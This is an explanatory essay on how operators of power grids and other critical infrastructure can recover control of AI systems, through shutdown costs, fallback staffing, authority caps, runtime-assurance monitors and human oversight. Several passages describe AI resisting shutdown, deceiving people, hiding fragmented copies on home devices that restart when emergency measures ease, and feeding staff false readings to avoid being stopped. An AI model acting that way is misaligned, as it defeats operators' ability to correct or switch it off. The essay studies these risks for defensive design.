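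Switching off an AI also doesn't necessarily stop the service it supports. If CAISO, the California grid operator, switched off its outage-review agents tonight, analysts would go back to the slower way of reviewing requests. They might miss things, but the electricity would keep flowing. For general-purpose AI in control rooms, the old methods are mostly still available. Older automation is harder to replace, since few operators have enough people to run a large grid by telephone for long. The fallback for general-purpose AI could also disappear without anyone noticing if staff gradually lose skills they no longer use.

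Relays and trading programs already act faster than people can. Language-model agents are slower than these systems but much faster than a human reviewer. CAISO's nightly run, for example, processes about one request a second. This speed does little direct harm while the output is a report, but if the agents could switch equipment at that rate, nobody would have time to check their actions.

The AWS outage of October 2025 is good evidence that interdependence makes recovery harder, because other systems kept failing after the database was restored. Electricity and telecoms also depend on each other, since phone masts need power and grid staff need phones. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher goes further, suggesting that losing digital networks for days could cause a complete supply-chain catastrophe. He acknowledges that nothing like it has happened before, but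 expects it because he thinks modern networks are more fragile than older ones.

The evidence about people who benefit from an AI is mixed and comes from outside infrastructure. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, in its essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owner took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it was back.

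The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a contrasting case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Cruise put driverless taxis on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had worse safety results, then lost its licence and fell behind. But few people depended on Cruise's taxis, and an AI that ran a city's buses would have many more defenders.

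The premise that the AI itself might resist depends more than the others on AI more capable than today's. In theory, staying switched on and having more resources help with almost any goal, so an AI might seek both without valuing either for its own sake. Sienicki and Sienicki note that this depends on the system and its constraints, and doesn't follow for every capable AI. Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which models deceived people or resisted shutdown. Those results make resistance more plausible, but they don't show that an AI could keep control of a power grid if the grid's staff tried to take it back.

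In one of Gruetzemacher's hypothetical cases, an AI splits up a copy of itself and hides the pieces on many home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds signs in the news that the authorities are relaxing their emergency measures, it restarts the AI, which now has information about how its first attempt failed. Gruetzemacher admits that an AI spread over home devices might be hopelessly slow, and that it would first need login details for all of them. No known incident comes close to this, though AI agents have broken into another organisation's computers, as happened at Hugging Face.

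An AI can also be hard to remove without resisting at all, like the backup agent in the gas-plant case.

A more general reason for pessimism is that AI abilities may grow faster than people's ability to control them. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control(t) is people's capacity to understand, limit and interrupt them. They caution that neither quantity has an agreed unit. The gap may also leave enough safety margin even while it grows, or already be unsafe even if it stays constant.

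### What it costs to stop

A simple model shows why losing the old methods matters so much. Let V be the value of the service per day, m the share of it that can run without the AI, and R the number of days needed to restore the rest. The cost of stopping the AI is

C = (1 − m) × V × R

and stopping is worth it when the harm expected from letting the AI run is greater than C. Gruetzemacher proposes a similar rule in words: the authorities should restrict or shut down infrastructure only once an incident threatens about as much damage as the shutdown would cause.

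The figures in this table are invented, with V set at $1 billion a day.

| Share that runs without the AI | Restored in 2 days | Restored in 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.2 billion | $2 billion |
| 40% | $1.2 billion | $12 billion |

The most expensive case costs 60 times as much as the cheapest. The weaker fallback accounts for a factor of six and the slower restoration for a factor of ten. An operator could cause both problems by cutting the staff who know the old methods and no longer maintaining the old software.

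Suppose the AI, if left running, might cause a disaster costing $50 billion. The operator with the good fallback should stop it once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.4% (0.2 / 50). For the dependent operator, the threshold is 24% (12 / 50). In the first hour of a fault, staff seldom know whether the chance is 5% or 30%, so the dependent operator will probably leave the AI running. According to the model, this may well be the right decision, so control can be hard to regain even if everyone involved is sensible and honest.

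If the AI resists, this gets worse because attempts to stop it may fail. If a failed attempt does as much harm as a successful one and prevents nothing, a 50% success rate doubles the dependent operator's threshold to 48%. At a 20% success rate, the threshold is 120%, so even certain disaster wouldn't justify an attempt.

Some of the model's simplifications make stopping look too expensive. It assumes that no service returns until day R, when all of it does. If service returned steadily over the 20 days, the cost would be $6 billion instead of $12 billion. The model also gives every part of the service equal value, but an operator that can supply only 40% of the power will send it to hospitals and waterworks first. And it treats stopping as all or nothing, although the operator may be able to revoke the part of the AI's authority that is causing trouble and leave the rest.

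Other simplifications understate the losses from stopping. Daily losses grow as an outage continues, since one day without power spoils food, but after 20 days people may have no clean water. V covers a single service, but other services that depend on it lose money too. R must also include the time needed to confirm that the fault is gone because, as Gruetzemacher points out, lifting emergency measures too early restarts the emergency. The model treats m and R as known, but an operator that has never run without the AI is guessing at both, and might plan for an m of 90% and get 40%.

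The model also compares the costs only once, while a real operator faces the choice repeatedly. As the AI keeps running, experienced staff leave and more systems come to rely on it, so stopping it may go from slightly too expensive this year to far too expensive in five years. On the other hand, an operator that waits a few hours may learn that the alarm was false.

Finally, an operator may be reluctant to stop the AI because it would be blamed for the resulting blackout, while the harm from leaving the AI on may fall mostly on customers and neighbouring systems. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem behind past races to cut safety in mining, meatpacking and steamboats, where companies could pass the consequences of poor safety on to others until regulation made them bear those consequences themselves.

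### Slow adoption and layers of protection

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that society will get into this position. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

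Control may be hard to regain partly because complex models fail in ways that tests miss. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which in effect gave the model the answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain in which greater capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. They disagree with people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, partly about where to intervene in this chain. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from a capable enough AI, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep it from getting the power. For work that is too fast for people, such as parts of nuclear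 reactor control, engineers can build narrow automatic tools and leave people in charge of the whole system. Audits, monitoring, automatic stops and existing safety rules would add more protection. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in requiring a person to approve every decision, because they expect that the person would approve decisions without checking them or that a less safe competitor would win.

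This describes today's grid control rooms fairly accurately, but it is less convincing as a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an AI to prove itself on less important work before anyone trusts it with more, but a short trial can easily miss rare, serious mistakes. They also allow for exceptions, such as unusually intense competition or a company so large that its mistakes are catastrophic. Their example is a company whose agent controls almost every consumer device. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

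The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis tools, but in a study the group cites, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without their institutions' involvement. The group accepts that AI faces more barriers in industry. A grid engineer can't connect a chatbot to a substation as easily as a doctor can open one on a phone. But the engineer can still ask a chatbot for advice, so AI could influence a control room before the grid operator has decided to adopt it.

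Slow adoption also doesn't protect against outsiders. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. They list power grids and hospitals among the systems that lack adequate defences. Their main answer is resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

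### Making recovery possible, then cheaper

Gruetzemacher also bases his argument on resilience, and proposes two kinds. One would ensure that people can always stop an AI, even if doing so causes heavy losses, which would make recovery possible in cases where it is now impossible. Large power plants and grids would have a physical shutdown that people control and nobody can bypass over a network, and restarting them would require two people to identify themselves in person. Autonomous robots would stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from equipment in human hands.

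The idea is to rely on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can get around, so that people needn't outwit the AI. An AI that can't reach the switch over a network has to try something less likely to work, such as persuading a guard. In the model, such limits raise the chance that stopping works. If that chance rises from one in five to nearly certain for the dependent operator, its threshold falls from 120% to about 24%.

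The other kind of resilience reduces the cost C by making the shutdown itself less harmful, for instance through food supplies, medicines and backup power that don't depend on the systems being shut down. Backup power is also useful in ordinary storms. If m and R return to 90% and two days, the lower C reduces the threshold to 0.4%. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know that people can live through it, and that this willingness might deter an AI from trying to take over. The deterrence argument is more speculative, since it assumes that the AI would weigh its chances as a rational opponent would.

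Nobody has tested these proposals against a hostile AI. Gruetzemacher says his examples have limitations, calls for experts to list every condition that must hold for recovery to be possible, and is unsure which organisation could manage such a large effort. A reliable shutdown switch also creates a new danger, because anyone who gains control of it, or uses it in a panic, can black out a region.

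Gruetzemacher considers resilience politically much easier than slowing down AI development. Kapoor and Narayanan also favour resilience, but are less optimistic about governments. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they call the US government's record so far underwhelming. Researchers have studied, for example, how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher, no state has acted on their findings.

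### Losing one level and keeping the others

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, starts with what people want to achieve and considers the AI afterwards. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control requires being able to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way; and parts whose own goals fit the overall one. Goals come in levels, and people who lose control at a lower level may keep it at a higher one.

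Suppose an AI agent sets the output of a city's power plants. The city has three goals, from lowest to highest: get the right output from each plant, keep the power on, and keep residents safe. If the agent goes wrong, staff lose control of the output. If they can run the plants by telephone, they can still keep the power on. If they can't, the city can keep residents safe by opening heated shelters with their own generators while engineers restore power and control of the plants.

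On this view, people keep control if each level can keep working when the one below it fails, and can help rebuild it. The agent may be beyond repair, but the city can do without it as long as the electricity comes back. Chin and colleagues write that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI.

This works only if the levels don't fail together. If the shelters order fuel through the same network that failed, they will go cold soon after the homes do. The approach can also hide a decline, because a city that falls back on its shelters every winter still controls its residents' safety but no longer controls much else.

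### Against a far more capable opponent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that layered safeguards, shutdown switches and fallback levels would not work against an AI far more capable than people. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that such an AI would win, probably by means nobody could predict, and that people wouldn't get a second try. Gruetzemacher cites them for the assumption that a loss of control can't be managed, and he thinks this assumption explains why so few researchers have studied how to manage one.

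The AI Futures Project makes a similar case using a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens. He says that a good password and some care with emails will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Spy agencies secure their computers, but they also work hard to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. Similarly, the group argues, limits and monitoring suit AI systems close to human ability, but the safety of much more capable systems depends on their not wanting to defeat those controls.

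The AI Futures Project still values control measures. In its scenario, a mediocre control system gains enough time for humanity to survive. It also agrees that such measures might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such a rapid takeoff and don't expect AI to be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI.

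Even the most intelligent AI can't remotely operate a hand-operated breaker that has no network connection. But this physical limit doesn't help if staff see no reason to open the breaker. The AI could feed them normal readings, which would put them in the position of Wiener's factory owner, or persuade them to wait another hour. Separate instruments would make false readings easier to spot, but nobody can test whether they would be enough against an AI that doesn't exist yet.

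Yudkowsky and Soares's objection doesn't apply to accidents, because nothing is working against the repair. Gruetzemacher expects accidental failures to stop once someone disconnects the systems involved from one another. Operators therefore have good reason to keep trained staff and hand-operated switches even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Other policies require choosing between the two views. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available, so that defenders can use it and no single company controls it. They concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

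## Setting limits on what the AI may do

An operator can make a loss of control cheaper to recover from by limiting in advance what the AI is able to change. The limits have to work whatever the cause, because in the first minutes nobody will know whether a bad target, unfamiliar weather or a hostile agent is behind the fault. The work has four steps:

1. List every point where an output of the AI can change equipment or orders.
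2. For each point, find the worst the AI could do before anyone could act.
3. Cap that harm by limiting how large a change can be, how quickly changes can follow one another, and how many sites or suppliers they can reach.
4. Enforce the caps with equipment or software that the AI can't alter.

### Finding every point where the AI can act

Operators can easily leave things off the list. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to record every AI component and every component that relies on one. Some suppliers now build AI into the devices they sell, so an operator may own AI it never decided to buy. The agencies want contracts to disclose such features and let the operator turn them off. In the gas-plant case, the list should have included the backup copy of the agent.

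An AI that can't operate any equipment may still belong on the list. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by Tim Roxey and a working group of control-system suppliers, gives a fictional example. An employee sets the maximum power that an electric-car charging station may draw, following advice from an AI assistant that relies on a machine-learning forecast. The forecast is wrong, the station overloads its power line, and the line disconnects. The AI only supplied a number, which became a limit in another system. The briefing's remedy is software that checks such limits against live measurements from the grid.

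Stix and colleagues propose limiting an AI's deployment context (its job and where it does it), its affordances (the tools and connections it has) and its permissions (what it may do with them). They focus on these because researchers don't agree on which AI abilities would make a loss of control possible, or at what level. An outage-review agent connected to the grid's switching system has the affordance to open breakers, even if its permissions only let it read data. Stix and colleagues would remove every affordance and permission that the task doesn't need. They class infrastructure as a high-stakes context because faults there do severe harm and can spread before anyone responds. Operators should trace how a failure could spread to other systems, and sometimes decide not to use AI at all.

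Where there is a choice, removing an AI's connection to a system is safer than withholding permission to use it, because an attacker, a careless administrator or a capable agent might change a permission setting. For AI that only needs data, CISA and its partners recommend a design in which the operational technology (OT) network sends readings out, preferably through a one-way link, and the AI has no standing connection back into it.

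### How much can go wrong in 2.4 seconds

Take an imagined 50 Hz grid whose running generators have a combined rating of 20 gigawatts (GW), and suppose an AI wrongly switches off 1 GW of power plants. The missing energy comes out of the spinning generators, and the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

df/dt = ΔP × f0 / (2 × H × S)

Here ΔP is the lost power, f0 is the normal frequency and S is the combined rating of the generators. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full rated power. If H is 3 seconds, the frequency falls by (1 × 50) / (2 × 3 × 20), or about 0.42 Hz per second. If nothing responds, the frequency falls by 1 Hz in about 2.4 seconds.

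Calculating from the stored energy gives the same answer. The machines hold 3 × 20 = 60 gigawatt-seconds, and this energy is proportional to the square of their speed. A fall of 1 Hz is 2% of the speed, so it releases about 4% of the energy, or 2.4 gigawatt-seconds. A shortfall of 1 GW uses that up in 2.4 seconds.

In continental Europe, relays begin disconnecting customers at 49 Hz, which this grid would reach in those 2.4 seconds. On a real grid, batteries and other plants would start to respond within that time and slow the fall in frequency, but no person could notice the mistake, understand it and reverse it that quickly. Asking a person to approve the action beforehand helps only if that person spots the error.

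A cap on the capacity that one AI controls does help.

| Power the AI can switch off | Initial fall in frequency | Time to lose 1 Hz if nothing responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 0.42 Hz per second | 2.4 seconds |
| 500 MW | 0.21 Hz per second | 4.8 seconds |
| 200 MW | 0.08 Hz per second | 12 seconds |
| 100 MW | 0.04 Hz per second | 24 seconds |

Even 24 seconds is too short for most people to work out what has happened. The cap helps mainly because grids keep automatic reserves for the sudden loss of a large plant, and these reserves can also cover a small enough mistake by the AI. Suppose this grid has 800 MW of reserve and its largest plant produces 600 MW. The reserve could cover the loss of that plant and the AI's worst mistake at the same time if the AI controls no more than 200 MW, but not if it controls 500 MW.

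The cap has to apply to all the agents together, since five agents built on the same model might make the same mistake at the same moment. It should cover the total change over the time staff need to rebuild the reserve, perhaps 15 minutes, because an agent limited to 200 MW per command could still send five commands within a second. The operator also has to plan for the grid's weakest hours. Wind and solar plants usually contribute little spinning mass, so on a windy night the inertia constant H might be 1.5 seconds, and the same 1 GW mistake would lower the frequency by 1 Hz in 1.2 seconds.

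The steps are the same for an agent that places orders, although the time scale is longer. If nobody checks a hospital's medicine-ordering agent over a three-day weekend, the operator should ask what harm three days of bad orders could do. A spending limit would prevent it from buying far too much, but the agent could still cancel deliveries, so the operator should also block any order change that would take stock below a set minimum.

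### Safety systems that trip the equipment

An independent safety system has its own sensors and logic. When a measurement passes a set limit, it trips the equipment (disconnects it or shuts it down), whatever the main controller is doing. According to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, US nuclear plants in the 1990s used circuit boards that read temperatures, pressures and flows and could shut down a reactor from full power without staff action. Engineers could test the boards' logic rigorously. Small computers later replaced the boards, with software well over 20,000 lines long, the most that some engineers think they can check by mathematical proof.

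For some of the most dangerous systems, engineers wrapped the complex controller in a simple logic device that they could test completely. The controller can act freely within the limits the device enforces. The same arrangement can work for AI because engineers only have to understand the device.

The two layers must not share a weakness. If they use the same pressure sensor, one false reading affects both. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering with AI agents, cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about digital controls is a software fault repeated in every identical copy. The established defence is to build the layers to different designs.

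Tripping a power plant protects its equipment but may disrupt the power supply. If a relay disconnects a 1 GW plant to save its turbine, the grid frequency falls just as fast as if an AI had switched the plant off. An AI that pushed several plants towards their limits at once could therefore cause a blackout even if every safety system worked correctly.

### A simple controller that takes over

Runtime assurance tries to avoid the shutdown by handing control to a simpler controller. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* credits to the computer scientist Lui Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that it was originally designed for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment without endangering the equipment. Simplex has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe, a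 simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system for avoiding collisions with the ground, whose simple controller always rolls the aircraft and then pulls up.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller early enough for it to succeed. Suppose an AI runs the pumps that fill a water tank 10 metres deep, and at full power the level rises 5 cm a minute. The monitor checks the level once a minute, and the simple controller takes four minutes to close the inlet valve. The AI could turn the pumps to full power just after a check, so the water might rise for five minutes, or 25 cm, before the valve closes. The monitor must switch at 9.75 metres to prevent an overflow. If the pumps filled the tank twice as fast, it would have to switch at 9.5 metres.

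The calculation doesn't depend on how the AI works or what it is trying to do, so it holds even for a hostile AI, provided the AI can't tamper with the level sensor, the monitor or the valve. This is useful because testing before use can't guarantee that a learning system will meet only conditions its designers foresaw, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues.

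*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional design, in which the simple controller then stays in charge permanently. One false alarm would end the benefit of having the AI. Phan and colleagues propose retraining the complex controller and switching back to it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also allows a return once the system is safe and stable. For the tank, the return level should be well below the switching level, perhaps at 9 metres, because otherwise control could pass back and forth every few minutes, much as AWS's health checks kept removing and restoring working equipment.

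Engineers normally have to prove in advance that a simple backup controller is safe, which limits how capable it can be. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made during operation. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks did not collide, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

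Grids are harder to protect in this way than tanks or aircraft. No single action makes a grid safe the way closing the valve makes the tank safe, and different companies control the grid's parts. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) acknowledges that adapting Simplex to systems with many components is difficult. It proposes that each component have its own safety check and guarantee certain behaviour as long as its neighbours keep their own guarantees. This seems reasonable for a microgrid or a group of power plants. On a national grid, somebody would have to write down thousands of these guarantees and keep them up to date.

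### Harm within the limits

The delivery agent that stops serving its 50 remote customers wouldn't trigger any of these protections, because it stays within its budget, its vehicles are safe, and no measurement passes a limit. An AI could also wear out turbines by running them for months just below their maximum temperature.

The operator can add limits to cover some of this harm, but only for problems somebody has thought of. A limit can also be wrong, like the one in the charging-station story, and a monitor will enforce it as reliably as a correct one. If an AI only gives advice, there may be nothing to measure until a person acts on the advice.

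### Where governments and suppliers draw the line

CISA and its partners are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They report that predictive machine learning typically runs close to the equipment, while language models run in the business network. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual operation, and the operator should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must become to trigger the switch. The agencies also leave open whether tools for explaining an AI's decisions are good enough for OT, which is another reason to enforce limits from outside the AI.

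The guidance gives no figures for how much an AI may control, so each operator has to calculate the limits for its own equipment. Following the guidance is voluntary, though laws may impose duties.

The suppliers in Roxey's working group propose a more specific "bright line". In the most critical systems, such as those whose failure could cause a cascading blackout, generative AI (the kind that includes chatbots) may guide staff, but a person must make every decision. It may take limited actions alone only in the least critical systems. The suppliers draw the line between high and medium criticality, but their table also requires a person to decide at the medium level, so in practice the line is one level lower.

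The proposal would let conventional machine learning act alone even in the most critical systems, on the grounds that it is deterministic and engineers can test it. This is the weakest part of the proposal. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can still be wrong. Jim's forecast came from conventional machine learning, and it was wrong.

### Google's cooling systems

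The data-centre cooling system that Google announced in 2018 is an early, well-described example of these limits in use. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that DeepMind and Google had first built a system that only recommended settings. The AI was given more authority because the staff supervising it found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether the savings were possible without the manual work.

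The new system took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted how different settings would affect energy use. It discarded settings it had little confidence in and checked the rest against limits that staff had written. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen settings against a separate set of limits. If the AI broke a limit, control passed automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Staff could override the AI at any time and return to the ordinary rule-based controls. This design is close to runtime assurance. Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable but don't report how often the ordinary controls had to take over.

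Researchers from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane later tested a similar system at two other sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports three-month trials in which the AI and Trane's ordinary controller alternated, usually daily. Cooling used 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other.

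The limits for an AI system that controlled a shopping centre's cooling were hard to write down. The system needed 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, such as temperatures. It could guarantee the limits on actions, but it could keep to the others only if its predictions were right. Building managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but had trouble listing every rule in advance. Sometimes the rules together left no permitted action, and some were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too. A grid operator can expect its first list of limits to contain mistakes as well.

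*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout, but commercial use has continued. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a system for cooling sites across the network of TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company. Gao now runs Phaidra, which sells AI control for data centres. Its *Liquid Cooling Agent* claims to have cut temperature spikes from 5–6°C to about 1°C in tests with NVIDIA and other companies, and to have reduced reaction times from minutes to seconds. These are a vendor's figures, but if they are right, staff have much less time to notice a mistake than they did in 2018.

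### What the limits cost

Google kept its AI within a narrow range of settings and accepted smaller savings. Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later, and Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the savings from the earlier advisory system at around 40%. The figures for the two systems may come from different sites and baselines, so the gap between them can't be assumed to show how much the limits reduced savings.

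The trials by Luo and colleagues suggest that some limits would only slightly reduce the AI's benefits. The AI saved the most energy when the weather was cool and demand was low, and less when the equipment was running near its maximum. An operator could therefore return to the ordinary controller in the hottest hours, when a mistake would probably do the most harm, and lose little of the savings. This may not apply to power grids, where staff say they most need help during emergencies.

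Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI on the 20 GW grid cuts running costs by 3% at the plants it controls, which cost $50 per megawatt-hour to run. It would save $1,500 an hour with 1 GW and $300 with the 200 MW cap, so the cap costs $1,200 an hour, or about $10.5 million a year. The cap is worth that if it prevents a mistake that would otherwise cause a $1 billion blackout more than about once every 95 years.

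Limiting how fast the AI can change output might cost less than limiting which plants it controls. The operator could let the AI adjust the full 1 GW of plants, but by no more than 200 MW in total in any 15 minutes, and without the ability to switch a plant off. That would probably keep most of the savings. It is less robust, however, because a device has to enforce the limit correctly every time, whereas an AI with no connection to the other 800 MW has no way to adjust those plants.

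Stix and colleagues expect economic pressure to weaken such limits as AI becomes more useful, and warn that a more capable AI might persuade staff to loosen them. They recommend reviewing the limits at set intervals and whenever the risks change. In such a review, a year without incidents under a 200 MW cap is weak evidence of what the AI would do with 1 GW. A log of the commands that the cap blocked would be better evidence.

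## Keeping staff able to take over

Limits on an AI's authority keep its mistakes small, but people still have to notice and correct those mistakes, and sometimes run the equipment themselves. Control-room staff need information, time, skill and authority whether they approve each action or supervise the AI and step in, though these take different forms in the two roles.

| | Approving each action | Supervising and stepping in |
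|---|---|---|
| Information | What the action will change, and evidence that doesn't come from the AI | The state of the whole system, kept up to date all shift |
| Time | Enough to check before the action is due | Enough to notice a fault and respond before it does harm |
| Skill | Recognising a bad proposal | Recognising a fault, then doing the AI's job by hand |
| Authority | To say no without penalty | To take over without asking anyone |

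A reviewer who is good at spotting bad proposals may still be unable to run a dozen power plants. Staff may also have formal authority to overrule an AI but be reluctant to use it. One reason, according to Allan Tucker, an AI researcher at Brunel University of London, is that an expert who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing with the AI may feel safer (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

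### How much one person can check

Suppose an AI makes 600 changes an hour and a careful check takes 30 seconds. One person working without a break can check 120 of them, or 20%. Checking all 600 would take five people.

Industrial plants have faced a similar limit with alarms. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the main alarm standards treat 12 new alarms an hour as the most that one person can manage over the long term. The AI's 600 changes are 50 times that number. The comparison is loose, because an alarm may need several minutes of diagnosis while a check needs only a yes or no. But the person checking will usually have alarms to handle too. A study of 37 control desks, reported in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, found an average of 2.3 alarms every ten minutes in normal operation, or about 14 an hour, which is already slightly above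 that limit.

People also miss problems when they do check. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, says engineers typically assume that staff in a well-designed system will fail to respond correctly one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure might be one in 100.

If one change in every 1,000 is harmful, the AI makes about 14 harmful changes a day. One person who checks a random 20% and misses a tenth of the errors lets nearly 12 of them through. Five people checking everything let through 1.4 a day, or about one a week if they miss only one in 100. Even these estimates may be optimistic, because HSE's figures are for responding to a demand such as an alarm, and a wrong proposal that looks reasonable is probably harder to catch. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency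 called automation bias, which the EU AI Act mentions in its rules on human oversight.

The operator could reserve the 120 checks for changes that could do the most harm. Staff could also approve a range of settings for the next hour and let the AI move within it. They would then supervise most of the changes, so they would also need to be able to step in.

### Why watching is harder than doing

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the human part of the work harder, because designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which usually includes the emergencies. She was writing about factories and aircraft, but most of her argument doesn't depend on the type of automation.

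Skill fades without use. Experienced staff can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct. After years of watching a machine, an experienced operator may have become a beginner again. When that person has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also noted a concern that, while the first people to supervise an automated plant often used to run it by hand, their successors won't have those skills.

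Taking over also requires knowing the current state of the process. Staff who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once must do so with much less information.

Watching closely enough to keep that picture current is difficult too. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if the operator installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, staff have no obvious way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

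Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. People did a navigation task with help from a rule-based expert system, which then failed. Those with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control people had kept while working with the system made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working things out to passively receiving answers. This suggests that staff who make some decisions themselves will be readier to take over than staff who only watch. However, the study used a laboratory task and measured the delay straight after a failure, not skill lost over years.

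### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic on autopilot, with two copilots at the controls and the captain resting. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up sharply, and in less than a minute the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. It stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift, and hit the sea about four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

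The engines and control surfaces responded correctly throughout. According to the official investigation, no display showed a wrong airspeed for much more than a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it, and the crew never understood that they were in a stall. They also did not start the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings. Neither copilot had been trained to carry out that procedure or fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

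The crash is only partly a case of lost skill, since nobody had taught the copilots this skill. Investigators also pointed to surprise, poor coordination in the cockpit and displays that didn't make the fault clear. They criticised the safety planning for assuming that a crew would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and then find the right procedure. The copilots failed to steady the aircraft, which made it much harder for them to understand what was happening.

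An operator that expects staff to take over from an AI is probably making the same assumption. The comparison with autopilots is weaker in other respects, because an autopilot isn't a learning system, and a control room usually has more people in it and can call for help.

### Doctors with and without AI

Some of the most direct evidence on whether AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics used the AI on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

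The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. If the AI caused the whole difference, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found in about one in 17 of these patients.

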